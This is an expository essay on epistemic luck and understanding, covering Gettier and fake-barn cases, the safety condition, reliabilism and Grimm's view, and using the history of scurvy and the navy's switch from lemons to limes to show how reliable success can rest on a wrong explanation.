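# Epistemic luck and unexplained success: when being right does not show that one understands why

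## Knowledge and being right by luck

Epistemic luck is luck that bears on whether someone's belief is true, or on how they came to hold it. Philosophers who study knowledge have agreed since Plato that a lucky guess is not knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* recounts Socrates' example, from Plato's *Theaetetus*, of a jury that arrives at the truth through hearsay or a speaker's rhetorical skill. Philosophers have found it much harder to say which kinds of luck prevent knowledge, and why. Someone can also be right, even repeatedly, without understanding why the right answer is right, and much of the vocabulary for describing that failing comes from the older debate about luck and knowledge.

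The best-known example in that debate is a stopped clock. Someone glances at a clock, sees that it reads 12:15 and believes that it is 12:15. The belief is true, but the clock stopped some time ago, and the person happened to look during a minute when its hands were in the right place. A stopped twelve-hour clock shows the correct time for two minutes a day, so someone who checked it at random moments would read the correct minute about once in 720 attempts. Hardly anyone would say that the person in the example knows what time it is.

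The example is Bertrand Russell's. Griffin (2015), in *Russell’s Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, points out that Russell used it against the fairly crude idea that knowledge is simply true belief. The obvious fix is to require something more than truth, and for a long time most philosophers thought they knew what that was.

### Justified true belief

On the traditional analysis, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* sets out in its general form, a person knows that something is so if and only if she believes it, it is true, and she has justification for believing it, meaning good evidence or sound reasoning. The justification condition is meant to rule out guesswork, but it does not obviously rule out cases like Russell's stopped clock. Israel Scheffler saw in 1965 that one could easily add the missing justification to Russell's story. In Griffin's version,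 a repairer has just returned the clock with an assurance that it is in perfect working order. Someone who then reads the clock has excellent grounds for a true belief, but still does not know the time.

*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) changed the field by arguing that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. The argument has two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that justification survives deduction: if Smith is justified in believing one claim, sees that it entails another, and accepts the second for that reason, then Smith is justified in believing the second too.

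In one of Gettier's two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. His evidence is strong and his deduction is valid, but the president is wrong, and Smith himself will get the job. Smith also has ten coins in his own pocket, though he doesn't know it. His conclusion is therefore true, but only by coincidence, since his grounds for it were all about Jones.

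Roderick Chisholm's sheep example has the same structure but is simpler. A person looks into a field, sees what looks exactly like a sheep, and believes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog in disguise, but a real sheep is hidden behind a hill in the field. The disguised dog is bad luck, because it makes the evidence for the belief misleading, and the hidden sheep is good luck, because it makes the belief true anyway. If the real sheep had not been there, the person would have seen and believed exactly the same thing and been wrong.

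Philosophers tried several repairs. One was to require justification strong enough to guarantee truth. This would rule out every such case, but it would also rule out nearly all empirical knowledge, because people's evidence about the world is almost never that strong. Another was to forbid reasoning that depends on a false belief, as Smith's does. Brian Skyrms gave a counterexample in 1967. A man knows that matches of a certain brand have always lit and that he is holding one, so he concludes that it will light. None of his grounds is false, but the match is the first defective one the brand has ever made, and it lights only because a freak burst of radiation reaches it as he strikes it.

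Requiring a reliable process instead of evidence does not solve the problem either, as William Harper showed in 1996. Smith believes, through ordinary and dependable channels, that Jones owns a Ford. At noon a bomb destroys Jones's Ford, and at the same moment Jones wins another Ford in the state lottery. At one o'clock Smith's belief is true, and a process that is usually right has produced it, but he does not know that Jones owns a Ford. Each repair handled the last counterexample but failed on the next. By the end of the century a number of epistemologists had decided to address luck directly.

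### Which luck does the damage

Most of what anyone knows depends on some sort of luck. The sole survivor of a plane crash is lucky to be alive, and she knows that she survived. In 1992 Mylan Engel distinguished the luck that prevents knowledge from the luck that doesn't. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the distinction, a person has evidential luck when she is lucky to have her evidence but, given that evidence, it is no accident that her belief is true. She has veritic luck when, given her evidence, it is just a matter of luck that her belief is true. Suppose a bank robber's mask slips and the teller, who happens to be looking up, sees that the robber is the president of the bank. She was lucky to see his face, but once she had seen it, she was not lucky to be right about who he was, so she knows who robbed the bank. Smith's luck is veritic, so he would lack knowledge even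 if he had got his evidence in the most routine way.

Some cases are hard to assign to either category. In an example of Gilbert Harman's, an assassin kills a political leader, and the leader's associates, fearing a coup, announce on television that the bullet hit someone else. Jill has read the true story in a newspaper that went to press before the announcement. She usually turns on the television when she gets home, and if she had done so this time, she would not have known what to believe. Engel thinks Jill knows, since her evidence is accurate and she was lucky only in not encountering the false report. Hamid Vahid disagrees because she could so easily have lost her justification. But Vahid's principle also seems to imply that the bank teller, who could easily have been looking down into the cash drawer, lacks knowledge, which is a serious objection to the principle. Most writers agree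 with Engel at least that luck in having the evidence does not usually prevent knowledge.

A second famous example shows that veritic luck comes in more than one form. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) describes a man named Henry driving through the countryside and identifying a cow, a tractor, a silo and a barn for his son. The barn is real, and Henry has excellent eyesight and a good view of it. But he does not know that the district he has just entered is full of papier-mâché barn fronts, which travellers on the road cannot tell from real barns. He has not yet come across one. Goldman expects readers to say that Henry knows he is seeing a barn when the fakes are not mentioned, and to withdraw that judgment when they learn of them.

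The traditional analysis cannot explain that change of mind, because Henry's belief, its truth and his evidence are the same in both versions. Goldman's own earlier theory, which requires the fact to cause the belief in a suitable way, cannot explain it either, since a real barn causes Henry's belief through ordinary vision. In the 1976 paper, Goldman proposes that knowing requires being able to tell the actual situation apart from the relevant alternatives. He observes that the thing on the hill could have been a mere front even without the fakes, but their presence makes that possibility relevant. Dozens of papier-mâché barns along the road seem to matter and a single one in Sweden seems not to, but Goldman gives no general rule for when an alternative is relevant.

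Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, names the two kinds of luck that distinguish Henry from the person looking at the field. The sheep case involves intervening luck, in which something goes wrong between the belief and the fact, but the belief is true by coincidence. The stopped clock is another example, since the clock has failed but happens to show the right time. Henry's luck is environmental. He believes there is a barn because he sees one, so nothing goes wrong in the actual case, but his surroundings made error likely.

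People are less sure that environmental luck rules out knowledge, as Pritchard admits. Ernest Sosa is willing to say that Henry knows. When Colaço, Buckwalter, Stich and Machery put such cases to members of the public in 2014, older people were less inclined to say that the protagonist had knowledge. An intuition that varies with age is weak support for a theory. Philosophers are similarly unsure whether environmental luck rules out understanding.

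### Safety

Pritchard starts from luck in general, which he distinguishes from improbability. His example is a bet that he, a philosopher, will win the 100 metres at the next Olympics, at odds like those of a national lottery. Losing the lottery is mildly bad luck, but losing the bet is not a matter of luck, even though the chances of winning are about the same. The lottery loser nearly won, because only a few coloured balls would have had to fall differently, whereas a great deal about the world would have to change for Pritchard to win the race. On this account, an event is lucky when it happens but fails to happen in a wide range of nearby possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and it is nearer the less it differs from how things did go. Luck therefore comes in degrees. Someone whom a sniper's bullet misses by inches is luckier than someone whom it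 misses by a yard.

Applied to belief, this yields the condition called safety. Roughly, a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives Pritchard's more exact version. The relevant worlds are the nearby ones in which the person forms a belief on the same matter in the same way as she actually did. Her belief is safe if and only if it is true in most of those worlds and in all of the very close ones. Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa have defended stricter versions that allow no false belief in any close world. Williamson also denies that one can work out which cases are close enough to count without already relying on judgements about who knows what, so on his view safety can help us understand knowledge but cannot serve as an independent test for it.

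Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick defended an older rival to the safety condition, called sensitivity. It requires that if the belief had been false, the person would not have held it by the same method. Whether a belief is sensitive therefore depends on the closest possible world where it is false, however remote that world is. A golf fan's belief that the seventy-two players at the Masters will not all make a hole-in-one on the same hole is safe, but it is not sensitive, because the fan would still have believed it even if they all did.

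The belief formed by reading the stopped clock and trusting what it shows fails the safety test. Suppose the person could easily have checked the clock as much as ten minutes earlier or later. Counting by the minute, that gives twenty-one possible times. The belief that it is 12:15 is true at one of them and false at the other twenty, including the two closest to the actual time. A working clock's hands would have moved with the time, so the person's belief would have been true at all twenty-one.

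The bank teller passes the test, even though she too could easily have missed the truth. In the nearby worlds where the mask stays on, she does not form a belief about the robber by seeing his face, so those worlds do not count. In the nearby worlds where she does see his face, she identifies him correctly. Counting only the worlds where she uses the same method separates evidential from veritic luck.

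Henry judges by how things look from the road. If a front had stood on that spot, or if he had looked at the next building, he would have formed a false belief by the same method. Either change would have been small, so his belief is unsafe, even though his eyes were working and the barn was there. But a belief about the next building would strictly have been a different belief, because it would have been about a different object. Whether such errors count against the belief he actually has is one of the main points in dispute about safety.

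A method that almost always succeeds can still produce unsafe beliefs. Someone who concludes from the long odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, yet most philosophers say she does not know it until she sees the result. She can know it by reading the result in a good newspaper, even though misprints are more common than jackpots. Pritchard explains this by saying that the world where her ticket wins is very close, for the reason already given, and that the closeness of an error matters more than its frequency. This also answers critics who say safety must be strict to handle lotteries but lax to allow everyday inductive knowledge. The answer is ingenious, but it depends heavily on judgements of closeness. A misprint also requires only a small change, and it is not obvious that a world with a misprint is further from ours than one where different lottery balls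 are drawn.

### Hard cases

A necessary truth could not have been false, so neither could a belief in it. If safety requires only that the particular belief could not easily have been false, then every belief in a mathematical truth is safe, even one adopted on a coin toss. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes also has a safe belief by this standard, although the method is invalid.

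Pritchard replies by widening the condition, so that a belief is safe only if the same basis would not have led to a false belief in nearby worlds, even about a different question. Neither belief meets this condition. The coin could easily have landed on the side that recommended a false answer, and the pupil could easily have met 13/34, crossed out the threes, and got 1/4 again, this time wrongly. The change is natural, and it also deals with the difficulty about Henry, because his mistakes about neighbouring buildings now count against him.

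This test has a problem, though. Crossing out the shared digit works for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98 as well as for 16/64. If a worksheet contained only those four fractions, and the pupil was unlikely ever to see any others, the method would produce no errors in nearby cases, and the belief would pass the test. One can insist that other fractions are always close enough to matter, but then something besides closeness determines which cases count as nearby.

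Roland and Cogburn (2024), in *Pritchard’s Epistemology and Necessary Truths*, argue that Pritchard's reply fails outright. They also argue that his separate requirement of cognitive ability does not save the theory, because the sort of case that led him to introduce the requirement also defeats the completed account. In their view, restating safety as a condition about risk, as Pritchard has done more recently, does not help either. They close with a suggestion they call radical, that what goes wrong in these cases is a failure at the level of belief rather than a matter of luck or risk. On that view, safety would have no special problem with necessary truths, but only because it would no longer be what explains why the coin-tosser does not know.

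The choice of method causes problems even for ordinary facts. Suppose, as in an example Peter Murphy took from Saul Kripke, that some of the district's few real barns are red and some are blue, but all the fakes are red. Mary sees a blue barn. Her belief that it is a blue barn is safe because there are no blue fakes, but her belief that it is a barn is unsafe because a red fake could easily have fooled her. So Mary would know that it is a blue barn without knowing that it is a barn, which is hard to accept because the second follows trivially from the first. Pritchard's wider condition may avoid this result by treating both beliefs as products of one method, going by appearances from the road, which makes both unsafe. But the definition doesn't settle whether to describe the method that way or as going by the appearance of blue barns, which would make both beliefs safe.

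Other critics accept that the beliefs in their examples are unsafe but maintain that they are still knowledge. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh imagine a man drinking a glass of pure water and believing that it is pure. The woman beside him has just won the lottery. Had she lost, she would have slipped an undetectable toxin into the glass out of spite, so his belief could very easily have been false. But she won, and he seems to know that the water is pure.

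Christoph Kelp's example also uses a clock. A demon wants Chris to believe that it is 8:22 when he comes downstairs, and will tamper with the clock if necessary. Chris comes down at exactly 8:22, so the demon leaves the clock alone. Chris correctly reads an accurate clock, but if he had come down a few minutes earlier or later, the demon would have made it show 8:22 and he would have been wrong.

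Pritchard denies knowledge in both cases. He argues that Chris is, for practical purposes, consulting a stopped clock. On his account, we are tempted to attribute knowledge because nothing in fact interferes, so the person succeeds through their own abilities, and we mistake this achievement for knowledge. This explains the temptation reasonably well, but it is less clear that it gives anyone a reason to resist it. Henry's case was supposed to show that knowledge requires safety, so people who think Henry may have knowledge are unlikely to change their minds when told that his belief was unsafe. Pritchard's best support is the general idea that someone who knows has not run a high risk of error, and a reader who finds this convincing will also agree with him about the water.

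Baumann, in *No Luck With Knowledge?*, attacks the wider assumption that knowledge excludes luck. The starting point is again Russell's stopped clock. A woman reads the clock at the moment when it is right and immediately uses it to set her own watch, which had also stopped. Two minutes later she looks at the watch and correctly believes that it is 12:17. If she did not know the time when she read the clock, she does not know it now. But suppose the watch is so accurate that it needs no resetting for decades. A year later she reads the correct time from it, as she has done many times. Baumann thinks most people would now say that she knows the time. Yet the watch is right only because of the original coincidence, and the passing of time does not seem to remove luck, just as a lottery win is no less lucky ten years later.

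How much this proves depends on how far back one looks. If the watch's correct setting counts as part of the situation, her reading is safe, since the watch would also have been accurate a minute earlier. If the setting can vary, she could easily have carried a wrong watch for a year. A defender of safety can say that the luck is by now evidential, meaning that she is lucky to have a good instrument, and that this kind of luck doesn't prevent knowledge. Baumann partly concedes this, noting that even the two-minute case looks less lucky when described simply as reading a reliable watch that someone set to the correct time. But the defender then has to say when during the year the luck became evidential, and there seems to be no such point.

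The opposite sort of counterexample is a belief that is safe but still looks lucky. Jennifer Lackey constructed one in 2006 by modifying Henry's case. Janice drives into a farming community full of fake barns and looks at the only real one. But the residents have a strict policy of putting their real barn at the southernmost end of their land, and Janice grew up in a house on that spot and would never have looked anywhere else. Her belief could therefore not easily have been false. Still, neither the policy, which she doesn't know about, nor her nostalgia gives her better grounds for thinking that she is looking at a barn.

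Some philosophers conclude that a theory of luck should start with reasons and turn to possible worlds later. This reasons-first approach tests whether a person's reasons for a belief remain good given everything else she has evidence for and the facts she is unaware of. A fact that would undercut her reasons is a defeater. The fakes are a defeater for Janice because they break the link between looking like a barn and being one, and the details that make her belief safe do not repair that link. Suppose instead that a newspaper had falsely reported fakes in a county that has none. The report would count against her reasons, but the fact that the reporter was mistaken would fully restore them, so she would still know. The approach therefore explains Janice's case, which safety cannot. Its supporters add that safety gives the right answers elsewhere only because our judgments about which worlds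 are close already depend on our judgments about whose reasons are good.

The difficulty is defining a defeater. Theories of this kind are older than safety, but their defenders never agreed on a definition, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If a defeater is any true statement that would shake a person's confidence, then someone who watches Tom Grabit steal a library book doesn't know that he stole it, because Tom's delusional mother has been telling herself that Tom was miles away and his twin was in the library. A narrower definition counts only statements that the person already has reason to think false. Under that definition, a man who remembers locking his front door knows that it is locked, even though his wife has since come home, unlocked it, and locked it again when she left, which she usually forgets to do.

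## Reliable success without knowing why

Someone who reads a stopped clock at the right minute could easily have been wrong. One way to remove that luck is to use a method that is nearly always right, and much ordinary knowledge seems to come from such methods. Most people can recognise a friend's face at a glance without being able to say which features they went by. A method counts as reliable because its results nearly always match the facts, so someone can use it successfully without knowing why it works.

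### Process reliabilism

In 1979 Alvin Goldman, who had published the fake-barn example three years earlier, proposed a theory of justification based on reliability. In its simplest form, the theory is that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. Eyesight and memory are reliable because they yield mostly true beliefs, unlike wishful thinking. Even valid reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions, so Goldman required only that reasoning yield mostly true conclusions when its premises are true.

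This view is called process reliabilism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), it is appealing partly because reliability can be explained without related notions such as evidence or good reasons. Knowledge needs more than justification, and in discussing knowledge the entry distinguishes global reliability, over all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, in the situation at hand and closely related ones. Reading clocks is globally reliable, but reading Russell's stopped clock is not locally reliable. Goldman's 1986 account of knowledge combines the two kinds of reliability.

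Neither kind of reliability requires the believer to know anything about the process. Philosophers called internalists object that a person who knows something must have good grounds for it that she could find by reflection. Externalists, including reliabilists, deny this. Three examples have dominated the debate.

In 1980, Laurence BonJour imagined a clairvoyant named Norman, whose power is completely reliable in the conditions where he uses it. Norman has no evidence either way about whether such powers exist or whether he has one. One day his power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, and he has nothing else to go on. BonJour concludes that Norman is irrational to believe this. As far as Norman can tell, it is only a hunch, and the reliability of his hunches doesn't make it reasonable for him to trust one when he has no idea that they are reliable.

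Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman has evidence against his own belief. If he were clairvoyant, he should have noticed by now that odd convictions came to him and later proved correct. He hasn't, so he ought to conclude that he has no such power and drop the belief. This reply gives the verdict most people want, but it makes justification depend partly on what Norman should infer from his own point of view, which is close to what the internalists were asking for. The reply is also weak if this is Norman's first vision, since he would have had no earlier ones to notice. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that several more recent reliabilist replies also fail, and proposes one that depends on whether a person's faculties are functioning properly.

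In a 1990 example by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants an accurate thermometer and a tiny computer that generates thoughts in the head of a man called Mr Truetemp. Truetemp finds himself thinking that it is, say, 104 degrees, and accepts the thought without wondering where it came from. His beliefs about the temperature are as accurate as anyone's. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, because he has no idea that these thoughts are trustworthy.

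A reliabilist can answer that the reliability belongs to the device and not to Truetemp. Carter, in *A Problem for Pritchard’s Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, compares him to a man whom a demon strikes with lightning every 25 December. Nobody would credit the man with an ability to be struck. Carter's reason is that Truetemp can't set out to learn the truth, which simply comes to him. That can't be the whole explanation, because people don't choose what they see when they open their eyes either. It seems more important that the device isn't connected to the rest of Truetemp's thinking. If he had spent years checking his thoughts about the temperature against ordinary thermometers and had learned to rely on those thoughts, it would be much harder to deny that he knew.

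Reliabilists are most comfortable with the chicken sexer. In the philosophers' version of this job, she sorts newly hatched chicks by sex with great accuracy, but could not find any grounds for her judgements by reflection. Internalists are reluctant to say that she knows. Reliabilists reply that she has a real perceptual skill, and that people often have skills they can't describe. In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard (2012) adds that the example is persuasive only because her skill agrees with her other ways of forming beliefs. If she judged two chicks to be of different sexes while they looked exactly alike to her, no one would be tempted to call her judgement knowledge.

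Her employer could partly answer the internalist's complaint by showing her the results. If she learned that she had been right about 980 of her last 1,000 chicks, she would have an excellent reason to trust her next judgement, but she would still have no idea what it was about a chick that made her judgement right. A track record can give someone reason to trust a method without explaining why it works. Internalists and reliabilists can agree about this even if they disagree about whether her judgements count as knowledge.

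### The thermometer that is always right

Pritchard gives his own example, in which a man called Temp finds out the temperature of a room by looking at an ordinary thermometer outside his head. He is right every time, but the thermometer is broken, and its reading drifts at random within a certain range. A helper hidden in the room controls the thermostat and, whenever Temp looks, makes sure that the room is at whatever temperature the thermometer shows. If it had shown 23 degrees instead of 19, the room would have been at 23.

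No belief that Temp might have formed this way would have been false, so Temp's beliefs are safe, even on the wider condition that Pritchard uses for mathematical truths. Pritchard still says that Temp doesn't know the temperature, and it is hard to disagree.

According to Pritchard, the beliefs have the wrong direction of fit. The room's temperature depends on the thermometer's reading, whereas a working thermometer's reading depends on the room's temperature. A log of readings and true temperatures would show perfect agreement in either case. Telling them apart would require interfering, for instance by opening a window on a cold day. The reading on a working thermometer would then fall, while Temp's would keep drifting as before and the helper would turn up the heating to match. Pritchard argues that no refinement of safety could capture this difference, because safety conditions concern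 only whether belief and fact agree across a range of possible cases.

The same point holds in a second case, which involves no helper. Alvin has a brain lesion that, among other odd effects, makes him believe he has a brain lesion. A belief formed in this way is always true, but Alvin is right in spite of his cognitive abilities, not because of them.

Pritchard therefore adds an ability condition to the safety condition. A person knows something only if her true belief comes from her cognitive ability, by which he means a reliable belief-forming disposition that fits in with her others. She need not be able to say how it works, so the chicken sexer meets this condition. Pritchard thinks knowledge requires both conditions because neither guarantees the other. The person who mistakes a disguised dog for a sheep is using good eyesight, but his belief is unsafe. Temp's belief is safe, but it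 is true because of the helper.

Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, objects that the ability condition fails to guarantee the right direction of fit, which is why Pritchard introduced it. Temp's case suggests how the difficulty might arise. He has good eyesight, he learned to read thermometers as everyone else does, and the habit fits with the rest of his thinking. The habit is also completely reliable as long as the helper is on duty. On a plain reading of the condition, then, Temp's beliefs are products of ability. Pritchard can sensibly reply that the helper, not the ability, explains why they are true, but this changes the condition. It now concerns what explains the success as well as which dispositions were at work, which brings it close to a stronger theory, that knowledge is success explained by ability. Pritchard rejects that theory, partly because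 it has trouble with lottery cases.

If someone asked Temp why he is always right, he would presumably say that the thermometer responds to the room's temperature. He has an explanation for his success, but it gets the dependence backwards.

### Outcomes and accounts

Whether a correct outcome was lucky and whether anyone has the right account of why it was correct can vary separately, which gives six combinations. Two of the examples below come from the literature on luck. Carter describes Steff, who correctly predicts rain a week ahead from the patterns in a snow globe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dylan, a card player who guesses that the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts.

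| | Correct account | Wrong account | No account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lucky outcome** | A reader picks the one sound tide guide from a shelf of bad ones, learns how the moon and sun raise tides, and predicts the next spring tide correctly. | Steff believes that the patterns in her snow globe indicate the weather, and it does rain. | Dylan guesses the jack of hearts and is right. |
| **Reliable outcome** | A doctor cures scurvy with vitamin C, knowing that the patient's body lacks it. | Temp believes that his thermometer responds to the room. | The chicken sexer sorts chicks accurately and cannot say how. |

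An account of why a process works has to belong to someone. The chicken sexer may have no account of how she succeeds while her employer has a wrong one, and a person who uses a machine may be mistaken about how it works whether or not the machine contains anything like an account of itself. The rows also need a qualification, because a process is reliable only in the conditions where people use it.

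Philosophers who ask whether understanding can be lucky argue about cases like the reader with the tide guide. Theories of understanding are attempts to describe what the doctor has. AI systems that produce correct answers by an unintended or unknown route belong with Temp and the chicken sexer. The practical difference between a wrong account and a correct one appears when conditions change, as the British navy found with scurvy.

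### Lemons, limes and scurvy

Scurvy results from a diet without vitamin C. It loosens the teeth, causes bleeding under the skin and eventually kills. It was common on long voyages because sailors lived on salted and dried food. *The Conquest of Scurvy* (Lloyd, 1963) reports that 1,051 of the 1,955 men who left with Commodore Anson in 1740 to sail round the world died, nearly all from scurvy.

People had long known that citrus fruit helped against scurvy. Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* describes four ships that left England in 1600 to establish the East India Company. On three, 105 men died of scurvy before reaching Bombay. The crew of the fourth had a daily ration of lemon juice and arrived healthy enough to do all the unloading. Lemon juice worked because it contains vitamin C. It also contains roughly a hundred times as much citric acid, which makes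 it sour but has no effect on scurvy. Vitamin C is itself an acid, ascorbic acid, but other acids cannot take its place.

Evidence that acidity was not the cure appeared early. On 20 May 1747 James Lind, a naval surgeon, divided twelve scurvy patients on HMS *Salisbury* into pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. After six days, one of the two men eating oranges and lemons was fit for duty, and the other was well enough to nurse the rest. A second pair took vinegar three times a day, and a third took elixir of vitriol, a medicine made with sulphuric acid. If acidity cured scurvy, those four men should also have improved. Lind found that gargling with the vitriol left the men's mouths cleaner, but he saw no benefit to their other symptoms and no remarkable difference in the men who took vinegar. He also recalled that a marine named Walsh had developed scurvy the year before, after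 taking elixir of vitriol for three weeks.

Hughes, in *James Lind and the cure of scurvy*, considers the controlled comparison Lind's real contribution and the citrus result more or less lucky, since earlier writers had already recommended the fruit. Such a comparison can show which remedy works without showing which ingredient is responsible. Not knowing the ingredient, Lind recommended in *A Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753) preserving the juice by keeping it just below boiling for several hours, until a quart bottle could hold "the acid, and virtues" of twelve dozen lemons or oranges. This preserves the citric acid but destroys much of the vitamin C, the ingredient that cures scurvy. The James Lind Library finds it unsurprising that later observers could detect no benefit from the concentrate.

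The navy finally began issuing lemon juice regularly in 1795. Each man received an ounce a day, with sugar, once he had been at sea for some weeks. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and only two between 1806 and 1810. Other conditions at sea may have improved in those years, but such a large fall leaves little doubt that the juice worked.

Some evidence even seemed to favour acidity. In 1800 the naval physician Thomas Trotter, in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid*, announced that he had cured scurvy with crystals of citric acid, and that they worked as well as the freshest fruit. His patient's gums stopped bleeding after the first dose, although the man was still eating salt meat. A ship's surgeon told Trotter that men taking the crystals were returning to duty while others on ordinary lemon juice remained on the sick list. Purified citric acid contains no vitamin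 C, so something else must explain the recoveries, perhaps impurities in the crystals or some fresh food in the men's diet. Trotter thought it strange that the acid kept its power after boiling and two chemical reactions, but he was content not to investigate further.

In about 1860 the Admiralty replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Historians and popular writers disagree about why. The BBC's *James Lind* attributes the change to the lower price of limes and to Lind's idea that lemons worked because they were acidic. Ask Biologist's *Why are english sailors called limeys?*, from Arizona State University, says that doctors expected limes to work better because they are more acidic. Lloyd thinks the reason is hard to establish, and suggests that limes were cheaper and that their botanical name, *Citrus medica acida*, was misleading. Even if cost decided the matter, anyone who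 credited the acid had no reason to object, since on that view limes were at least as good.

Limes were much worse than lemons at preventing scurvy. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) reports animal experiments in which fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice, and preserved lime juice was useless. Lloyd's table of vitamin C content puts fresh lime juice at half the level of lemon, but the lime juice sailors drank was not fresh.

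The failure became obvious in the Arctic. HMS *Investigator* had gone there in 1850 with lemon juice, and its crew stayed almost free of scurvy for two years despite great hardship. In 1875 the *Alert* and the *Discovery* went with plenty of lime juice, but by the end of the first winter their crews were suffering badly from scurvy. The Admiralty appointed a commission to find out why, but it reached no satisfactory conclusion.

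Nobody had noticed a problem in the roughly fifteen years since the change, for ordinary reasons. Scurvy can take four to eight months of bad diet to appear, and steam had already shortened most voyages, so navy ships could carry a nearly worthless remedy because their crews seldom needed one. Sailors had also long called lemon juice "lime juice", so the change was easy to miss and people trusted the new ration as they had the old one.

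The earlier successes could not have revealed the mistake in any case. Every ration of lemon juice contained both the acid and the vitamin, so crews would have stayed healthy whichever of the two prevented scurvy. Ten thousand more healthy sailors would have strengthened the case for lemon juice without favouring either explanation. Only a remedy that contained one without the other could do that, such as vinegar, which Lind had already tried.

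When lime juice failed, many doctors lost confidence that fruit and vegetables could cure scurvy. The Jackson-Harmsworth expedition to Franz Josef Land, in 1894–97, seemed to confirm their doubts. A sledging party without lime juice stayed well by eating fresh bear meat, while men on the ship developed scurvy despite taking lime juice every day with their tinned and salted meat. Fresh meat contains some vitamin C, but the result looked like evidence that tainted meat caused the disease. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), a medical editorial, still described the value of vegetable food and lime juice as an old article of medical faith. At about that time, a paper read to the Royal Society denied that either lime juice or fresh vegetables could prevent or cure scurvy. The British Antarctic expeditions of 1901 and 1910 chose their provisions according to the tainted-meat theory, and Chick has little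 doubt that Captain Scott and his companions had scurvy when they died.

Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich had by then produced a similar disease in guinea pigs by feeding them only grain, which let researchers test foods one at a time. During the First World War, researchers at the Lister Institute in London compared lemon and lime juice in guinea pigs and monkeys, and a search of Admiralty records showed that the navy had switched from lemons to limes. One monkey developed severe scurvy on a small daily ration of fresh lime juice, and the same amount of fresh lemon juice cured it.

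## Grimm's account: understanding as knowledge of what depends on what

A ship's surgeon who credited the acid in lemon juice could keep a crew healthy on fresh lemons, and so could a doctor who credits the vitamin C. But only the doctor understands why the crew stays healthy. The natural explanation is that only the doctor knows the cause.

Philosophers of science have mostly accepted that explanation. Peter Lipton, for example, thought that understanding takes no special "super-knowledge", only more knowledge of the ordinary kind, about causes. But by the early 2000s several leading epistemologists, including Linda Zagzebski, Jonathan Kvanvig and Catherine Elgin, had concluded that understanding is not a kind of knowledge at all. In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) defends the older view. His argument has four premises:

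1. Understanding a natural phenomenon requires being right about what it depends on, and people can be wrong about whether they understand.
2. Like knowledge, understanding excludes getting the explanation right by certain kinds of accident, a claim he supports with variants of the Gettier and fake-barn cases.
3. Understanding requires grasping how one thing depends on another, which is more than assenting to the statement that it does.
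4. Knowledge requires belief, and some beliefs include grasping as well as assent.

Grimm concludes that, on balance, understanding is a kind of knowledge. These premises do not entail that conclusion, but they remove the main reasons for denying it.

### Truth and transparency

Zagzebski thinks that understanding something means seeing how pieces of information fit together. Nobody can see a connection that is not present to the mind, so she infers that people are directly aware of what they understand. Knowledge is different because it requires truth, which no one can check just by examining their own mind. Someone may therefore know a thing without knowing that she knows it. But Zagzebski holds that understanding is transparent to the person who has it, meaning that "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands".

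Grimm replies with the example of a broken refrigerator. Someone opens the door, notices that the light is off, and finds the inside warm. He sees that the cord is unplugged and thinks he understands why the refrigerator stopped. In fact, a short circuit stopped it, and someone else then unplugged it because they feared a fire. His sense of understanding is as strong as it would have been if the unplugged cord had been the cause, but he does not understand why the refrigerator stopped.

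One could say that he still understands that refrigerators need electricity. Grimm answers that this too is a claim about how the world works, and that looking inward cannot confirm it. Zagzebski also suggests that people learn to identify and correct their mistakes within established practices. But astrology is an established practice, and an astrologer may have the same experience of seeing how everything fits.

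Grimm rejects transparency only in part. He allows that people may have transparent understanding of concepts, and that a person can usually tell what connection she takes to hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a state that fits this concession. Someone in this state, which Wayne Riggs calls intelligibility and Grimm has called subjective understanding, grasps how certain claims form a coherent picture, whether or not they are true. The man at the refrigerator is in this state, but ordinary speech suggests that it falls short of real understanding. A student who does badly in an examination says that she thought she understood the subject, and this retraction would make no sense if seeming to understand were enough.

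The example shows only that a plain mistake about the cause prevents understanding. It doesn't show whether a deliberate simplification also prevents it, a question that is Elgin's main concern and that Grimm sets aside.

### More than assent

Philosophers usually describe belief as taking something to be true. Grimm also describes it as assent, or mentally saying yes to a claim. If understanding is a kind of knowledge, and knowledge involves belief, then someone who understands the tides should assent to a claim such as "the tides exist because of the moon's gravitational pull."

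Assenting to an explanation does not seem to be enough for understanding. Grimm imagines that none of the gauges in his 1991 Volkswagen work and that his mechanic blames a bad ignition switch. Grimm then has excellent reason to believe that the switch is the cause, but he has no idea how a bad switch could have that effect.

Grimm uses a mathematical example to argue that hearing the rest of an explanation might not be enough for understanding. A teacher tells a pupil that a certain proof explains a theorem, and the pupil believes it. The teacher adds that the key is that one element is divisible by another, and the pupil believes that too, without seeing why it matters. They can go on like this through every step, but Grimm says one can "pile up assents as high as you like without getting a grasping". The pupil may end up believing every statement in the explanation on good authority and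 still not see how the theorem depends on any of them.

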